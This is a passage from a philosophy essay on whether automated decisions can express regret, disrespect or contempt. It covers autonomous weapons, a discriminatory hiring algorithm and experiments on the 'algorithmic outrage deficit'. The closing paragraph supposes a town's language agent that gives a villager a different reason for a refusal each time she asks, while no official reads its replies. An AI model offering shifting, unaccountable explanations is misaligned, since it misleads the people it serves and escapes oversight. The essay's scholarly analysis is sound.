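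The view is more plausible when the language leaves several interpretations open. Suppose the permit office's agent tells a villager, "You needn't come back." This could be a kindness, sparing her a second bus fare, or a dismissal. She could ask a human clerk which he meant. The agent would also answer if she asked, but it couldn't be reporting what it meant, because it meant neither. A shared language seems to be enough to make "I'm sorry" words of regret and a slur a slur, but without a speaker's intention it can't always determine what a sentence means.

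### Who answers for the words

Someone who makes a hurtful remark can usually explain what they meant, take it back and make amends. When a language agent makes such a remark in reply to a villager's question about a permit, it is unclear who should do these things. The programmers didn't write the remark, the officials who installed the agent didn't read it, and the villager didn't ask for it. The agent can print "I take that back", but this doesn't retract the remark if the agent never meant it.

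Philosophers call this sort of problem a responsibility gap, and have discussed it mainly in relation to weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the worry that if a sophisticated artificial intelligence caused harm, neither its programmers nor its commanders nor the machine would be morally responsible, so there would be nobody to punish.

For speech, the gap seems narrower than this suggests. Nobody can explain what the agent meant by a remark, but the town can disown it, correct it in public and compensate anyone it harmed, just as it could if someone had painted the remark on the wall of the permit office. The town has more to answer for than it would with graffiti, because it chose the agent and could have tested it.

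The town could also exploit the gap. Officials who would never dare to tell villagers they were unwelcome might be slow to repair an agent that told them so. Magnus and colleagues think designers have good reason to make clear to users who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures. The villagers need that information even more than the designers need to provide it, since without it they may spend their time arguing with the agent.

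### Killing by machine

The most developed argument about what machine decisions express concerns autonomous weapons, which identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. In Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, the objection is not mainly that such weapons would kill the wrong people. Sparrow concedes that in restricted settings, such as combat between submarines or aircraft, they might distinguish military from civilian targets very reliably. The objection is that using them would be disrespectful to the enemy soldiers they killed. It draws on Thomas Nagel's view of the ethics of war:

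1. Even in war, people must treat one another as persons, which requires a relationship between whoever attacks and whoever they attack.
2. In that relationship, the attacker acknowledges the other's humanity, and the facts about them that make it permissible to attack.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die, so the relationship is missing.
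4. So using the weapon fails to respect the person it kills.

Premise 3 is convincing only if the machine does the killing. If the weapon is a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing and can have a relationship with the victims. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away, and nobody who lays a landmine can know who will step on it. Sparrow notes that the people who call these weapons mere tools often praise them for making complex decisions without human help, and these claims are hard to reconcile. But Sparrow also thinks that at least some planned weapons will have no agency of their own, and so will only carry out their users' intentions.

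For weapons of that kind, Sparrow has a different argument. It relies on shared understandings of what counts as respect:

1. People must treat even their enemies in ways compatible with respect for their humanity.
2. Shared social understandings partly settle which ways are compatible with it.
3. Most people now understand sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin.
4. So sending one is disrespectful.

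Sparrow supports premise 2 with the example of mutilating enemy corpses. The dead don't suffer, yet mutilating them is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses, and which treatment counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. The argument doesn't depend on how the officer feels about the enemy, so it is a form of externalism about expression. It would apply even to an officer who saluted the enemy's courage before pressing the button.

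The evidence for premise 3 is rather thin. In the 2013 survey on which Sparrow relies, 55% of respondents opposed such weapons, but the researchers didn't ask them why. Some may have thought that robots would treat people like vermin, while others may have worried that robots would malfunction. Shared understandings can also change, and the argument might no longer apply if people got used to these weapons.

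In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, because accepted weapons transmit no more respect. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

This is a strong reply to the argument from Nagel, and Sparrow's own examples of missiles and mines largely concede it. It is weaker against the argument from convention. People can take two otherwise identical acts to express different things, such as keeping one's hat on in a church and in a synagogue. A defender of a convention need not find a deeper difference between the acts. However, if only a convention separates two weapons, it is hard to see why it should outweigh many civilian lives.

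Sparrow considers that people in a war zone might rather face autonomous weapons than frightened, badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns, but answers that this is hardly free consent, since someone is threatening them with one or the other. That seems right, but the point about civilian deaths depends on how much weight we give to the number of people who die, not on consent. Sparrow regards that number as only one consideration among several.

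Sparrow returns to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle widens it from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. This wider scope makes it harder to defend the idea that the machine is a tool. An officer who launches one weapon at one group of ships has at least made a decision about those ships. If software also chose the objectives and the timing, it would be harder to find a person who had made a decision about the victims for the weapons to carry out.

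### Whether an algorithm can demean

Amazon once developed a program that rated job applicants and marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and says it never used it. If a company did use such a program, would the rejections demean the women who received them?

On Hellman's account, demeaning people requires having power over them, and an employer has that power over applicants. Whether the low scores also express that women are less worthy of respect depends on the social context. In a society that long kept women out of technical jobs, marking down a chess captain because the word "women's" appears on her résumé fits the old pattern. If the program had instead marked down everyone who used a certain typeface, those applicants would have been right to complain that this was arbitrary, but it wouldn't have demeaned them, even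 if they had lost just as many interviews.

One difficulty is that the applicants never see their scores, whereas everyone on a segregated bus could see who had to sit at the back. But if Anderson and Pildes are right that an act can have a public meaning before anyone recognises it, then a secret score can have one too, and an audit would reveal that meaning rather than create it.

None of this requires the program to have an attitude, any more than a bus rule needs one. Whether anybody holds the attitude expressed depends partly on how the program came to discriminate. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, each of which could occur at the permit office.

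A programmer who despises the villagers might write a rule to give them low scores. The contempt would then be the programmer's, and the program would carry it out, just as the rulebook clerk may carry out the contempt of whoever wrote his rule. Or the town might train the program on the past decisions of the clerk who despises the villagers. Her contempt would explain the program's refusals, but she wouldn't be refusing anyone, and might have retired without knowing that the program existed.

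The program might also learn from accurate records of unfair conditions. Perhaps few villagers renew their permits because the market gives them the worst stalls, and the program learns to refuse people who probably won't renew. Even if nobody involved despises the villagers, the refusals could demean them if the town's history gives such refusals that meaning, because the town is using its power to turn them away. And if officials learn what the program is doing and leave it running, they show indifference themselves, whatever the programmers intended.

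### Less outrage at an algorithm

Bigman and colleagues tested whether people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because women systematically received lower ratings than men at the first stage of selection. Half read that a human-resources specialist gave the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. Participants then rated statements from 0 to 100. The statements about outrage concerned the discriminatory *actions*, because the researchers thought participants might not see an algorithm as a possible target of outrage.

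The table gives average ratings. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 in the United States | Whether it discriminated | 80.2 | 89.1 | 0.41 |
| The same 230 | Whether it was objective | 51.0 | 25.5 | 1.04 |
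| The same 230 | Whether prejudice motivated it | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.69 |
| 770 in the United States | Whether prejudice motivated it | 59.4 | 74.7 | 0.58 |
| The same 770 | Their own outrage | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |

Bigman and colleagues call the difference in outrage the "algorithmic outrage deficit". When they first ran the larger study, with 240 people, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), so they recruited more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. But they registered the larger sample in advance, and five further studies of discrimination by race, age or gender found the same effect. Its size ranged from 0.80 in a study of 122 people to 0.26 in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

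The proposed explanation is that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice. When the researchers controlled for perceived prejudice, no significant difference in outrage remained. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers measured perceived prejudice and did not vary it. People who were less angry for some other reason might therefore have rated the algorithm as less prejudiced. Another of their studies gives some further support, because participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it.

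The deficit doesn't clearly extend to the company that uses the algorithm. In a study of 458 people, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that didn't (23.6 against 11.4). Afterwards, they rated the two companies about equally badly (64.5 against 60.2, not a significant difference). When 211 other people compared a company that used an algorithm with one that used a human specialist, they judged the first slightly less harshly for discriminating and praised it less for treating women well. In a later study, participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

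Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage averaged 6.2 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.6 for a human. The deficit was larger among those who said they knew a lot about artificial intelligence, and absent among those who said they knew little. Those who claimed more knowledge may have understood better that an algorithm doesn't dislike anyone, or they may just have been more forgiving of their own field.

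These experiments show how people judge discrimination, but even a larger sample couldn't establish whether those judgments are right. In both versions of the story, the same women lose the same chance of a job. If Hellman is right that demeaning someone requires no bad motive, participants who were less outraged by the algorithm's actions may have let an irrelevant fact influence them. If motives do make discrimination worse, those participants were right to be less outraged.

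The ratings of prejudice raise a similar problem. Participants rated the algorithm slightly above the midpoint of a scale that combined several statements, including that it was sexist and that it disliked women. If machines have no attitudes, the algorithm did not dislike women. But some participants who called it sexist may have meant that its decisions were sexist, which could be true. Averaging the statements makes it impossible to separate judgments of the agent from judgments of its decisions.

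### Resenting the program

Outrage at what happened differs from resentment towards whoever did it. Resentment, on Strawson's account, responds to another's ill will or indifference. A machine without attitudes has no ill will. It gives the villagers' livelihoods no weight, but that is not enough for indifference in this sense, since a river that floods their fields gives them no weight either. Unlike the rulebook clerk, who could have asked what his rule was for, the simple program at the permit office could not have asked anything.

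Acting resentfully towards a machine may improve its behaviour, but this doesn't show that resentment is a fitting attitude towards it. Language agents respond to complaints, and a user who scolds one may get better work out of it. Kicking a vending machine sometimes releases the can, but that doesn't mean the machine deserved the kick. When a chatbot apologises for a mistake it never made, it is responding only to the complaint, since there was no wrong to respond to.

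A stronger answer is that machines might hold attitudes after all. If a language agent understood what the permits meant to the villagers and could have given this some weight, but didn't, it would be much more like the clerk. Whether any language agent meets this description depends on the disputes about belief and desire, and perhaps on whether the agent can care about anything. Someone unsure whether an agent meets it should also be unsure about resenting that agent. Either way, they would have good reason to complain to the town.

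The villager who faces the simple program is in a clearer position. The words "We regret" on the slip are the town's, since an official wrote them and had them put on every slip, so any hypocrisy in them is the town's too. If the town has the history that would make a clerk's refusals contemptuous, a printed refusal can also be contemptuous, because the town is still turning her people away. But the program does not despise her, and she has no reason to resent it. To find out whether anyone does despise her, she should ask who wrote the rule about addresses, and why.

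She may find this harder if the town replaces the program with a language agent. Anyone who can read a few lines of code can see that the simple program refuses every address in the river villages. The agent might apologise and give her a different reason each time she asks, and nobody at the town hall would have read its replies.
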